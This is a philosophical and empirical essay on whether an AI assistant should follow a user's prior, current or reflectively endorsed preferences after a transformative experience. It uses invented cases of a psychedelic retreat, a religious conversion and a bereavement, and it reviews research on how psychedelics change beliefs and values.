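# Whose values an AI assistant should serve after a user's transformative experience

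## What a transformative experience is, and the question it raises for an assistant

A transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, and also changes what she cares about. Becoming a parent is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* adds falling in love, losing a sense, religious conversion and the death of someone close, among others. Some people describe a session with a psychedelic drug in the same terms.

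People now discuss these experiences with AI assistants, meaning systems that converse with a person, may remember earlier conversations, and may act on the person's behalf, for example by sending an email or moving money. Sometimes, after the experience, a user wants help with something they would have refused a month earlier, and the assistant has some record of both preferences. The assistant then has to follow either the user's earlier preferences or their current ones, and the right choice is not obvious.

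### Three users and three answers

Three invented users will serve as test cases throughout.

Ana came home five days ago from a retreat where she took psilocybin, the psychedelic compound in "magic" mushrooms. She wants her assistant to help her resign from her job and give $40,000 to the retreat centre. She left no instructions for requests like these. But she used the assistant for a year before the retreat, mostly for work and for planning her savings, so it can make a fair guess at what she would have thought of them then.

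Daniel was a convinced atheist for most of his life, but eight months ago he became a Christian. Long before that, he had told his assistant to argue him out of converting if he ever considered it. He now wants help preparing for baptism, and the assistant still has the old instruction.

Ruth's husband died three months ago. She wants to sell her house and drop a retirement plan she had asked the assistant to hold her to.

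The three candidate answers need two definitions first. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, held at a particular time. A value is a lasting view of what matters, from which many preferences follow. An assistant could then serve:

- the user's **current preferences**, meaning what she wants now, after the experience. It drafts Ana's letter and sets up the transfer.
- the user's **prior preferences**, meaning what she wanted before, whether she recorded it (Daniel) or the assistant has to infer it (Ana). It argues with Daniel, as he once asked.
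- the user's **reflectively endorsed preferences**, meaning what she would stand by after informed and unhurried thought.

The third answer may differ from both of the others. On reflection, Ana might want six months' unpaid leave and a gift of $2,000, which she didn't ask for last month and hasn't asked for today. It is also the only one of the three answers that nobody can look up.

Ana's situation has real parallels. NDTV, summarising a 2025 report by MIT Technology Review, describes people who take psychedelics with a chatbot as their "trip sitter", normally a sober person who watches over someone on the drug. They use ChatGPT and specialised tools such as TripSitAI and The Shaman. One man, Peter, took eight grams of psilocybin mushrooms in 2023 after a period of hardship, and ChatGPT supplied a calming playlist. Such stories don't show how common the practice is.

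The language model inside an assistant generally keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The assistant's apparent memory is text that the product has saved, such as notes, summaries or whole conversations. Software gives the model some of that text when the user returns. Daniel's instruction therefore reaches the model only if the product saved it and the software retrieves it, and it arrives as a line of text with little to indicate how strongly he meant it or whether he would still want it to apply.

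Companies also train these models on ratings. People, or other models standing in for them, compare possible answers, and training makes the favoured kind of answer more likely. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, counts this technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, among the methods that infer people's preferences from their behaviour or responses. A rating records what somebody liked at one moment. Neither the Ana of last month nor the Ana of next year can rate the reply Ana receives today.

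### Paul's account

The philosopher L. A. Paul developed the current form of the subject in the 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Others had seen parts of the problem earlier. In 2006, Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that the usual standards of rationality don't apply to big decisions because they transform the person who makes them. Paul combined this idea with an older one about what experience teaches.

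Epistemic transformation is the gain of knowledge that only experience can give. Paul explained it in a talk, *The Transformative Experience* (2014), using the example of durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that Paul had never eaten. Some people find durian repulsive, and others call it the king of fruits. People say it is like eating vanilla ice cream next to a sewer, but even that vivid description does not tell you what it will taste like to you or whether you will enjoy it. Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, is in a similar position. She has read everything about colour but has lived all her life in a black and white room, and she learns what red looks like only when she walks out and sees a red fire engine.

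A personal transformation changes a person's core preferences, and so the kind of person she is. Tasting durian doesn't do this. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are both epistemically and personally transformative, and the example that made her account famous is becoming a vampire. You have one chance to become one. These vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, which sets the moral question aside. Your friends and family have all become vampires already and say it is fabulous, but when you ask for details, they tell you that a mere human can't understand. So you don't know what you would be choosing, or what you would miss if you declined. You do know that afterwards you would care about the things vampires care about.

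Bereavement also fits the definition, although nobody chooses it. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, doubts that anyone can know what it is like to lose a parent, or to receive a terminal diagnosis, without having gone through it. Paul thinks novels and documentaries help us sympathise, but we remain observers. If that is right, Ruth could not have known what her grief would be like when she wrote her retirement plan, however carefully she planned.

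### Where the usual method of choosing breaks down

Decision theorists have a standard method for choosing under uncertainty. A person lists the possible outcomes of each option and gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it would be for them. They then multiply each utility by the probability of that outcome and add up the products to get the option's expected utility. They are supposed to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

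Suppose Ana had tried this before she booked the retreat. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the session will change what she cares about, and a 60% chance that it will be an interesting week and no more, which she values at 3. Staying at home is worth 2. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Option | Her values change (0.4) | Her values stay the same (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, with the value of the changed life unknown | x | 3 | 0.4x + 1.8 |
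| Go, with the changed life judged by her values before the retreat | −10 | 3 | −2.2 |
| Go, with the changed life judged by the values she would then have | 10 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Stay at home | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first row contains an unknown, x, which is the worth to Ana of a life she cannot yet imagine. Her choice depends on it, because going beats staying only if 0.4x + 1.8 is greater than 2, which means x has to be greater than 0.5. This is worse than ordinary uncertainty. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella knows how she feels about getting wet and only has to guess whether it will rain.

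Now suppose Ana gets the missing information, because every former guest tells her that she will leave her career and be glad she did. Before the retreat, she thinks that life would be dreadful and rates it −10. Afterwards, she would rate it 10. She should therefore stay at home according to the second row, but go according to the third. More information would not help, since in both rows she already knows exactly what will happen. She still has to decide which set of values to use, and her choice helps determine which set she will end up with.

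Utilities also have no natural zero or unit, so the −10 and the 10 may not be on the same scale. Temperature scales solve this problem with fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. Villiger points out that comparing utilities between people would require at least two such points, and finds none. Comparisons between one person's earlier and later selves may face a similar problem, so any scheme for weighing those selves against each other, such as Richard Pettigrew's, has to address it.

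Paul argues against breaking the tie by asking people afterwards whether they are happy with the result. Suppose that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems content. Their contentment is no reason to have one, because the operation produced it. Paul's argument concerns someone deciding beforehand, but it also applies to Ana, who says that she has never been so sure of anything. If the session produced her certainty, that certainty is weak evidence that the session improved her judgment.

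One might reply on Ana's behalf that we shouldn't give the comparison with a lobotomy too much weight, and the reply has some force. We discount what a patient says after a lobotomy largely because the operation damages the patient's ability to think, and nothing so far suggests that Ana's ability to think has suffered. The earlier Ana would have found the whole plan distasteful, but that distaste came from the values now in dispute, so it is no more independent than her present enthusiasm.

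### Choosing in order to find out

In a passage from her book that The Marginalian (2017) reprints, Paul proposes that we "choose based on whether we want to discover who we'll become." Someone who decides to have a child should not pretend to know what parenthood will be like, but she can want to find out and accept that it will change her somewhat. Someone who declines can do so because she wants to stay who she is. Paul adds that this protects childless people from a familiar kind of condescension, because a woman may grant that she would be happier as a mother and still reasonably refuse.

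The proposal has won few supporters. *Transformative Experience* (Villiger, 2024), an overview of the literature, collects the main objections. One is that if the unknown feel of an experience can outweigh everything else we know about it, it could also outweigh the value of discovery. Another is that wanting to find out what something is like is a poor reason for doing it if it turns out to be horrible. A third is that the proposal doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, since both would satisfy her curiosity.

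A simpler difficulty in Ana's case is that she already learned at the retreat what a psilocybin session is like. Whatever value that discovery had, it gives her no reason to part with $40,000 now. She might want to discover what life without her job is like, but that is a new choice with its own unknowns.

Other critics deny that the problem is as deep as Paul thinks. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that we can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. In their example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience that they cannot describe, so you have every reason to look. Paul answers that a choice made this way is not authentic, because the chooser relies on other people's verdicts and not on their own grasp of the outcome. That standard of authenticity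 seems too demanding, since people take a doctor's word about how much an operation will hurt and nobody thinks the decision is less their own.

Ruth Chang goes further in *Transformative Choices* (2015), arguing that experiences about which we can know nothing in advance are very rare. Parenthood draws on capacities that people have used before, and other parents can tell you a good deal about it. You may not know exactly what it will be like, but you know that it is better than being boiled in oil, so you can assign it at least a rough value. The x in the table is therefore a number with wide error bars, which decision theorists know how to handle.

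Chang's second point matters more for the three users. Paul's account centres on what an experience feels like, but Chang thinks that this is usually not what transforms a person. Chang suggests that when Apple fired Steve Jobs, the firing itself changed him more than the feeling of being fired did. Military training can change a cadet through what it trains her to do. Sometimes the choice itself changes a person. A Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her income to volunteer in a war zone may become a different person by committing herself, before she has had any new experience.

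This fits Ruth well. Paul is probably right that she could not have known beforehand what grief feels like. But widowhood also changed her circumstances: the house is too big, the second pension has stopped or shrunk, and the plan was made for two people. Much of what she now wants may be a response to those changes. Baptism is a commitment in Chang's sense, so Daniel is partly asking for help in changing further. Ana is too. The session may have loosened her attachment to her old life, but resigning and giving away $40,000 would do much to determine what kind of life she has next. An assistant that carries out such a request takes part in the transformation, so it can't describe itself as merely serving someone whose transformation is over.

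Between them, these critics seem to me to have weakened the claim that nobody can know the value of a new experience in advance.

They have done less to address the other half of the problem. Even if Ana knew exactly what lay ahead, she would still face the second and third rows of the table, with two sets of values and two verdicts. One reply, which Villiger reports from defenders of standard decision theory, is that a rational agent uses the preferences she has when she chooses. Under that rule, Ana should stay at home if she decides before the retreat, but resign if she decides five days after it.

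### Before the experience and after it

Paul's question is for a person deciding whether to have a transformative experience. An assistant has to decide whose values to serve, usually after the user has already had the experience.

Ana now knows what the session was like, which gives her present preferences a kind of authority that her earlier ones lack. But she still lacks some knowledge that bears on her request. She has never lived without her salary, and after five days she cannot know whether her new outlook will last until spring. Similarly, Ruth has learned what the first three months of widowhood are like, but she doesn't yet know about the second year.

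The assistant is not choosing a life for itself. It can decline to help, help with part of the request, or ask a question first, and Paul's puzzle includes none of these options. It may also have a record of what the person said after the change, which she never has when deciding beforehand.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story by Derek Parfit that closely resembles Daniel's case. A young Russian socialist will one day inherit a fortune and fears that it will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. If we take him at his word, the later rich landowner is a stranger with no right to release her from any promise she made to the young socialist. Daniel's old instruction asked only for an argument, and a person can want to hear the case against something and then do it anyway.

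It also isn't clear that we should take the Russian at his word. The same encyclopedia discusses the philosopher Chan, who distinguishes two senses of being the same person. The convert is the same man as before in the metaphysical sense, but he may be someone new in the practical sense, which covers core preferences, goals and ways of navigating the world. The metaphysical sense matters a lot for an assistant, because one Daniel holds the account, owns the savings and will live with the results. So talk of "earlier and later selves" is best read as shorthand for one person's conflicting preferences at different times.

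### New values or new beliefs

What someone wants can change without a change in what she cares about. Suppose Ana wants to give the money because she believes the centre will close next month without it. She has always wanted to help places that help people, and her wish to give comes from that older preference and a new belief about where help is needed. If the belief is false, her reason for the gift is mistaken.

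Alternatively, Ana may have stopped caring about financial security, or started caring about the people at the centre as she cares about her family. In that case, the change is not based on some further preference, and there may be no fact that would show it to be a mistake. An assistant can remind her of her old reasons, but it cannot use the centre's accounts to prove her wrong.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the person would keep the preference if the belief turned out to be wrong. Would Ana still want to give $40,000 if the centre had ample reserves? Would Ruth still want to sell if she could comfortably afford the house? If Ruth says no, a spreadsheet can help her check whether she can afford it. It wouldn't address her reason for selling if she says she can't bear the rooms.

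The distinction is not always clear. A preference can have both kinds of support, as when someone values a community for its own sake and also believes that it keeps her sober. Information can also change basic values without giving a reason for the change. Ruth may care less about travel or company because of her news, but the news does not justify caring less in the way that a bank statement justifies spending less. And there are some beliefs that no one can check before Friday. Daniel wants to be baptised partly because he now believes that God exists. Arguments bear on that belief, but an assistant that waited for them to be settled would never help a religious user.

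Still, the distinction makes some cases easier. When a new preference rests on a checkable belief, all three candidate answers support checking that belief, since neither the earlier Ana nor the present one wants to give money to a centre because of a mistake.

### Can AI supply what the user cannot know?

An assistant has read far more accounts of grief, conversion and drug experience than any user could, and it may have years of her messages. Villiger argues that it still can't estimate x for her or tell her what she will want in a year, at least not in a way that would make a transformative choice rational.

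To predict how much someone will value an outcome, an AI system needs data on how much others valued it, but utilities do not transfer between people without the anchors described above. Ratings on a scale from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may use the words differently, and liking is only part of value. Inferring preferences from behaviour works for films but not for transformative choices, because people facing such a choice don't know which option is best for them, so their behaviour doesn't reveal it.

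Bioethicists have proposed a "personalized patient preference predictor", a model that would use a patient's emails and posts to estimate which treatment the patient would want. Villiger replies that such data only sorts the person into a narrower group. If someone watches a lot of baby videos, we can't infer how she would value parenthood without a generalisation about people who watch baby videos. The prediction therefore draws either on other people's values about the transformative outcome or on her own values about other things. In Villiger's view, a simulated future self does no better because it only imitates someone who has had the experience, so talking to a real parent should work at least as well.

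Finally, Villiger observes that even if all these predictions were accurate, the user would still have to decide how much weight her present and future preferences deserve, which is a normative question that predictions cannot answer.

Villiger assumes ideal conditions, with unbiased systems, rational users, and users who can roughly judge how accurate the predictions are. This mostly strengthens a negative conclusion, because if an ideal system can't do something, a real one can't either. The premise taken from Paul is weaker. If Chang is right that rough values are enough, then evidence about people like Ana is worth having, even though it isn't evidence about Ana alone. Villiger's earlier overview also mentions another way to make a transformative choice both rational and authentic, which is to reflect on one's past and present desires and consult testimony. An assistant can gather testimony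 and prompt reflection, and the 2026 paper allows that AI can be a useful partner for reflection in easier choices. The flat conclusion that AI cannot enable rational choice in transformative cases looks stronger than the argument supports.

The argument also changes after the experience. Ana can now report how she values what happened to her, so she has some of the information she lacked before. But the value of her life after resigning is as uncertain as it was.

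Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, raises a different worry about transformative decisions like this, which are hard to undo: an AI system can give people the appearance of a meaningful choice while weakening the agency they need to make one. A confident forecast of Ana's future happiness, even an accurate one, could have that effect if she stopped asking herself what she thought of the life it described.

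Villiger's final step still holds. With better data, an assistant could tell Ana how people usually feel a year after a retreat, or tell Ruth how widows fare after an early sale, and it should share that information. But it could not work out from those figures whether the preferences of last month, this week or next year should prevail. The figures are relevant, however, to how much is at stake in that question, because a conflict between old and new values matters less if the new ones tend to fade within weeks.

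## How far psychedelic experiences change beliefs and values

How long Ana's new values are likely to last is partly a factual question. In most older studies, researchers asked people only after a psychedelic experience how it had affected them. More recently, researchers have also questioned people beforehand or given some of them a placebo. Four of these newer studies are most relevant to Ana's case.

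Two studies are mainly about beliefs. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who were about to attend a psychedelic ceremony. *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status* (Nayak, White and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people who planned to take psilocybin, few of them at a ceremony. Two other studies are about values. *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) analysed a placebo-controlled trial. *Changes in neuroticism and values after naturalistic use of psychedelics and MDMA* (Calder, Diehl and colleagues, 2026) followed people who planned to take a psychedelic or MDMA (ecstasy).

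| Study | People | When they answered | What they rated | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timmermann and colleagues, survey | 866, of whom 122 are in the before-and-after tests | A week before, then 4 weeks and 6 months after | The same statements each time | None |
| Timmermann and colleagues, trial | 59 patients with depression | Before, and at 6 weeks | The same statements each time | An antidepressant |
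| Nayak and colleagues | 7,989 at the start, 657 at the end | Before, then 2–4 weeks and 2–3 months after | The same statements each time | None |
| Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues | 89 healthy volunteers | 8 and 85 days after | How much their values had changed since the session | Placebo |
| Calder and colleagues | 74 at one week, 58 at four | Before, then 1 and 4 weeks after | The importance of twelve values each time | None |

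### Beliefs about reality and religion

Timmermann's team asked people how far they agreed with thirteen statements, such as that there is another realm beyond the physical world which one can visit. Answers to nine of the statements correlated closely enough to form a single score for how far someone rejects physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical. After the ceremony the average score rose, with an effect size of 0.33 at four weeks and 0.46 at six months. The effect size is the average change divided by the spread of the individual changes, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Among the 53 people who had never taken a psychedelic before, the effect size was 0.73 at six months. Belief in fate also rose at four weeks, but in the sample as a whole the rise had disappeared by six months.

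The survey's headline figure is 866 people, but the before-and-after tests use the answers of only 122, about one in seven. People who fill in another questionnaire six months after a ceremony may well be people to whom the ceremony mattered.

The same paper includes a trial with a comparison group. Thirty patients with depression received two 25 mg doses of psilocybin, while 29 took the antidepressant escitalopram daily and had two 1 mg doses of psilocybin, too little to have much effect. Rejection of physicalism rose significantly only in the first group. The paper compares the two groups directly, despite Nayak and colleagues' objection that it doesn't, but it uses a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The result (p = 0.041) is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, while the ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.08, which is above it.

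Nayak and colleagues found much less change. Before taking psilocybin, 24.4% of their participants called themselves non-believers and 46.1% believers. Two to three months later, the figures were 25.4% and 46.6%. Agreement with materialism, idealism and dualism also barely changed. Participants did become more inclined to attribute consciousness to other things. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating rose from 0.85 to 1.38 for insects and from 0.64 to 0.95 for plants. The rating for rocks also rose slightly.

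The two surveys differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. All of Timmermann's participants planned to attend a ceremony or another guided session, compared with 2–4% of Nayak's. Nayak's team found that a ceremonial setting made no difference, but 2–4% of 657 is only 13 to 26 people, too few for a reliable test. Most of Nayak's participants were also experienced users. Among first-time users, agreement with materialism fell, which is closer to Timmermann's result, but this analysis was exploratory and the same group became, if anything, slightly less religious. Nayak's survey also had severe attrition, with only 8% of those who enrolled reaching the end.

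### Values

Calder and colleagues' study is the closest to Ana's situation, because they asked people directly what mattered to them. Participants rated the importance of twelve areas of life, including work, from 1 to 10. A week after the drug, the average rating had risen by 1.04 points for spirituality, 0.80 for family, 0.68 for citizenship and community life, and 0.57 for intimate relationships. At four weeks, only the rating for family was still significantly higher than before the drug, by 0.57 points. The rating for work did not change significantly at either point.

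The study had only 74 participants. The median participant had taken psychedelics or MDMA twelve times before, and 14 participants took MDMA on this occasion. The paper describes the other three values as back to baseline at four weeks, but only 58 people remained by then, so a smaller rise could have persisted without being detected. For all twelve values, the people who had rated a value lowest beforehand showed the largest increases. They had the most room to increase, but people who happen to give an unusually low answer also tend to give a higher one the next time, with or without a drug.

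Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues report longer-lasting changes. Their volunteers were randomly assigned 25 mg of psilocybin, 10 mg, or a placebo, and later filled in the Life Changes Inventory, a questionnaire originally developed for people who had come close to death. Its fifty items are each rated from −2 ("strongly decreased") to +2 ("strongly increased"). At day 85 the average change was 0.47 in the 25 mg group, 0.49 in the 10 mg group and 0.10 in the placebo group, almost the same as at day 8. Self-acceptance and appreciation of life rose most, and religiousness did not change. Concern with worldly achievement, the part of the questionnaire most relevant to Ana's resignation, fell by 0.24 after 10 mg. After 25 mg it fell by only 0.09, too little to distinguish from placebo.

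### Remembered change and repeated ratings

Value changes largely faded within a month in one study but held steady for nearly three months in the other. One likely reason is that the studies asked different questions. Calder's participants said how much family mattered to them that day, while Kerr-Gaffney's had to recall what they had cared about before the session and rate how much that had changed. Someone who thinks the session was important may remember her earlier values as more different from her current ones than they were.

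The best evidence for this comes from the same trial. Volunteers on psilocybin reported becoming more concerned for others. But the groups did not differ on scales of empathy and social responsibility, or on a personality test, all of which were given both before and after the session. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues say that this casts doubt on the Life Changes Inventory as a measure of change.

An earlier survey by Nayak's group asked people to rate from memory their beliefs before and after a psychedelic experience. In that survey, 36% said they had been non-believers beforehand and 13% said they were non-believers afterwards, a much larger drop than the group found when it asked people both before and after the experience. People's remembered ratings of consciousness in other creatures were also lower than the ratings that the later participants gave before taking anything, while the "after"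 ratings were similar. People exaggerating how sceptical they used to be would produce this pattern, but it doesn't prove that they did, because the two surveys questioned different people and the earlier one had advertised for those whose beliefs had changed. In *Learning from boundlessness*, which also surveyed people only afterwards, 65 of 90 said that their worldview or religious beliefs had shifted.

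This explanation doesn't fit Timmermann's survey, which used repeated ratings and still found a shift that was, if anything, larger at six months than at four weeks. In Nayak's survey, repeated ratings also showed an increase in attributed consciousness that lasted two to three months. The placebo group in Kerr-Gaffney's trial answered the same questions about remembered change and reported very little change, so the wording can't produce the effect by itself, though it may magnify an effect that people already expect or feel.

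Repeated ratings can also miss real change. If Ana gave family a 9 before the retreat and now feels she had never understood what caring for her family meant, she may well say 9 again, because she has changed what she counts as a 9. Someone who starts near the top of a scale also has little room to rise. On balance, repeated ratings are the better guide to whether a person's preferences have changed, because they don't depend on her memory of what she used to prefer.

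### Expectation, blinding and who takes part

A placebo group is meant to separate the effect of a drug from the effect of believing one has taken it. This works only if participants can't tell whether they received the drug or the placebo, and people given psilocybin usually can, a problem called functional unblinding. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues think it very probably happened in their trial, where 37% of the volunteers had taken psilocybin before and even the 10 mg dose had pronounced effects. A review of 112 randomised trials of psychedelics and related drugs, described by the University of Toronto's Temerty Medicine, found that only 33 had checked whether blinding had worked.

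How much expectation matters is less clear. According to a recent review, *On the meaning of "plasticity" in neuroscience and mental health research*, patients' expectations before psychedelic therapy have been an unusually poor predictor of how well they respond, while their general suggestibility has been a better one. That finding concerns recovery from illness. Expectation may have more influence on reports of changed values, since a volunteer who has heard that psilocybin makes people less materialistic knows what a typical answer looks like. In some trials, staff have suggested similar effects to volunteers. *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* describes an influential psilocybin experiment in which the session monitor conveyed an expectation of greater awareness and insight while preparing the volunteers. All thirty volunteers already took part in religious or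 spiritual activities, more than half of them daily.

This self-selection makes it hard to say what psilocybin would do to a randomly chosen person. It is less of a problem for Ana, who also chose to go on a retreat. But it leaves the cause of the change unclear, because someone who books a retreat may already be tired of her job.

Without a comparison group, a study also can't separate the drug's effects from those of a week away, new friends and the passage of time. One trial partly addressed this by giving people on the same mindfulness retreat either psilocybin or a placebo. *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin* reports that half of the psilocybin group later ranked the experience among the ten most meaningful of their lives, and another 35% put it in the top five. Most of the placebo group compared theirs to something that happens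 every month, year or five years. The psilocybin group also reported more life changes four months later, so the retreat can't be the whole cause, although these figures come from the same kind of questionnaire about remembered change.

Whether the psychedelic or the week away changed Ana's outlook matters less to an assistant than one might think, because the new outlook, if it lasts, will be just as much hers either way.

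### The relaxed-beliefs model

The leading explanation of how psychedelics could change beliefs is the model that Carhart-Harris and Friston (2019) set out in *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain*. REBUS stands for "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics". It starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will encounter and corrects its predictions when they fail. Each belief has a precision, roughly the confidence behind it, which determines how far new evidence can move it. In the simplest case:

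new belief = (old precision × old belief + evidence precision × evidence) / (old precision + evidence precision)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Ana rates her chances of being happy without her career at 2 out of 10, with a precision of 9. A moving conversation at the retreat suggests 8 out of 10, with a precision of 1. Her new estimate is (9 × 2 + 1 × 8) / 10, or 2.6. If the drug lowers the precision of her old belief to 1, the same conversation moves her estimate to 5. The conversation is no better as evidence in the second case, but it has more effect because her old belief has less weight.

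On this model, a deeply held, harmful belief, such as a patient's conviction that she is worthless, can loosen during the session and settle in a different form afterwards. Zeifman, Spriggs and colleagues (2025) ran the first psychological test of the model in *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)*. Eleven healthy volunteers took 1 mg of psilocybin and, four weeks later, 25 mg, and rated their confidence in beliefs they held. Their average confidence in negative beliefs about themselves was 72 before the larger dose, 57 four hours after it, and 50 four weeks later. The people whose confidence fell most also gained most in well-being.

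The fall at four weeks was statistically significant. The fall during the session was not, although the model is named after that relaxation. Participants were more confident in positive beliefs about themselves at four weeks than before, and their confidence in negative beliefs about other people was unchanged, so the drug did not weaken every belief. These results are preliminary, because the study had only eleven participants, who could almost certainly tell 25 mg from 1 mg. A later brain-imaging study, which Dolan (2026) summarised in *Psychedelic science breakthrough*, found that greater entropy in brain activity (roughly, less predictable signals) after one high dose predicted later insight and well-being. This fits REBUS's account of the brain, but it does not show whether people lose confidence in particular beliefs and then revise them.

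Even if the model is right that psychedelics relax beliefs, this mostly explains why beliefs become easier to change. Something else must determine the direction, since people in Timmermann's survey moved on average towards panpsychism, the view that mind is a basic feature of everything, and some became more certain of it.

### Suggestion and setting

The people nearby may influence how a psychedelic changes someone's beliefs. *Modulation of Social Cognition via Hallucinogens and "Entactogens"* describes two experiments with LSD. In the first, ten volunteers became more responsive to suggestions, such as that an arm was getting heavier. In the second, people on LSD moved their opinions further towards those of a group, but only when the group's opinions were already fairly close to their own.

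Timmermann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the ceremonies, where people who felt emotionally in step with the group changed their beliefs more. The strength of this link depended on how much they generally conformed to their peers. Those who already identified with the group beforehand felt more in step with it. The data are observational, and nobody recorded what the other people present believed, so the survey can't show that participants adopted those people's views. If they did, that would help explain why beliefs changed so little in Nayak's survey, where few people took part in a ceremony.

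Dupuis (2021), in *Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission*, follows one man, Adrien, at Takiwasi, a centre in Peru. His visions, and his understanding of them, gradually came to reflect what the ritual specialists told him and what the rituals implied. *Right-Wing Psychedelia* argues that the direction in which political and religious beliefs change depends on the setting and on what people already believe.

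This makes Ana's gift more worrying than her resignation. The retreat centre chose the setting, and its staff were the obvious authorities on what her experience meant and would also receive the $40,000. None of this shows that anyone did anything improper, and the LSD experiment suggests that people are most easily swayed towards opinions close to their own. The worry is about what she came to believe that week, since both experiments tested people who were on the drug and give no reason to think she is still unusually suggestible five days later.

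### Insights that feel true

Ana may say that the session showed her the truth about her life, as people often say of psychedelic experiences. *Knowing and being known* quotes William James, who wrote that mystical states carry "a curious sense of authority" long afterwards.

Outside drug research, the feeling of sudden insight is fairly reliable. *The Aha! Glow* reviews experiments with anagrams, magic tricks and similar puzzles, in which solutions that come with this feeling are more often correct than those people work out step by step. The feeling is informative in these experiments because people are drawing on what they already know, and the puzzles have answers.

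But experimenters can also produce false insights, which feel true but aren't. Vice's *The Insights Psychedelics Give You Aren't Always True* explains that a few simple tricks are enough, and that the feeling of insight can make an unrelated claim seem more convincing. McGovern, Grimmer and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated theory of false insights and beliefs under psychedelics*, combine this work with a predictive theory of the brain much like the one behind REBUS. An earlier version of the argument, *The power of insight*, proposes that psychedelics increase both the number of insights people have and their confidence in them, including false ones. This theory is based on related experiments, and nobody has counted how many psychedelic insights turn out to be wrong.

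It also doesn't follow that Ana is deluded. *Prediction of hallucinogen persisting perception disorder and thought disturbance symptoms* reports that delusional thinking was lower, on average, two weeks after a psychedelic experience than before it, and was still lower at four weeks. Before the experience, people who had used psychedelics more often tended to score higher on delusional thinking, but only weakly (a correlation of 0.11).

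Whether a false insight can be detected depends on its content. Jylkkä, Krabbe and Jern (2024), in *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics*, point out that metaphysical beliefs are often compatible with scientific facts, whereas a belief in telepathy can in principle be shown to be false. Ana's assistant can look for evidence if the session convinced her that the centre cures addiction, but not if it convinced her that the universe is conscious. It can partly check a claim like "I have hated my job for years", because her old messages about work are at least some evidence.

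Carhart-Harris and Friston suggest that therapists accept apparent insights, including recovered memories, as "psychologically real" without judging whether they are true. That may be good practice in a clinic, but it isn't enough to justify a bank transfer that depends on the insight being correct.

### What an assistant can infer about Ana

The measurements closest to day five, where Ana is now, are Calder's at one week and Kerr-Gaffney's at day 8. *The psychedelic afterglow phenomenon*, a review of effects in the first days and weeks, found only six studies of specific traits, values or attitudes, and researchers had measured only optimism more than once. This limited evidence suggests that people at Ana's stage typically rate spiritual and personal values higher than before, and that much of the rise may be gone within a month. So although her report is good evidence of what she cares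 about now, it is weak evidence of what she will care about in spring.

None of the four studies counted resignations or large gifts. In Calder's study, the importance participants placed on work did not change on average. If work now matters far less to Ana, she is unusual, and the rate at which other people's smaller changes faded may not apply to her.

The assistant would learn more from a second answer from Ana at four weeks than from any of these studies, provided that it asks in the right way. Questions like "How has the retreat changed you?" seem to draw out the largest changes. It would be better to ask her now how much her work and her savings matter to her, and then ask again in three weeks without reminding her of her first answer. The assistant also has her messages from before the retreat, a kind of record most researchers lack. These are relevant to her request because both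 concern work and savings. They contain little about her spiritual life, but that doesn't mean she had none.

**At six months**, the only guidance comes from Timmermann's survey, which measured views about the nature of reality. The studies of values stop sooner, at four weeks, 85 days, or, for the mindfulness retreat, four months. If Ana still wants to leave her job at six months, the afterglow is no longer a plausible explanation. But a lasting change would not show that her new values are wise or that she reached them independently. Timmermann and colleagues suspect that non-physicalist beliefs outlasted the belief in fate because psychedelic culture keeps reinforcing them. If Ana spends those months among people from the centre, her new values may last partly because those people reinforce them.

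All of these figures are averages, and individual changes can differ widely from them. The largest effect in Timmermann's full sample was 0.46 at six months. If the individual changes followed a bell curve, about 68% of people moved away from physicalism and 32% moved towards it. Calder's average rise of 0.57 for family could mean that almost everyone moved by about half a point, or that one person in ten moved by nearly six. The totals in Nayak's survey could also have stayed stable while some people came to believe in God and a similar number stopped believing.

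Some people's beliefs and values do change greatly after psychedelic experiences. *Navigating groundlessness* interviewed 26 people who had struggled after such experiences. One, an atheist and dominatrix, took vows as a Buddhist nun. Another, who had been thinking of becoming a rabbi, became a pagan. Eight moved from a materialist and atheist outlook to a spiritual one, and some of the interviewees' changes took years. The researchers chose people with difficult experiences, so these stories don't show how common such changes are. They do show that Ana could be at the start of a lasting change, even if most people in her position are not. Five days after the retreat, she would probably sound equally sure whether or not the change will last.

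## How far religious conversion and grief change values

Psychedelic sessions are over in hours, but Daniel's conversion has lasted eight months and Ruth's bereavement three. In *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that conversion does little to basic traits, such as how outgoing or anxious someone tends to be, but can greatly change a person's goals, attitudes, values, identity and sense of what life is for. Psychologists who study conversion usually start from this distinction. On this view, Daniel is probably about as sociable and organised as he was before, but he may use those qualities for different purposes.

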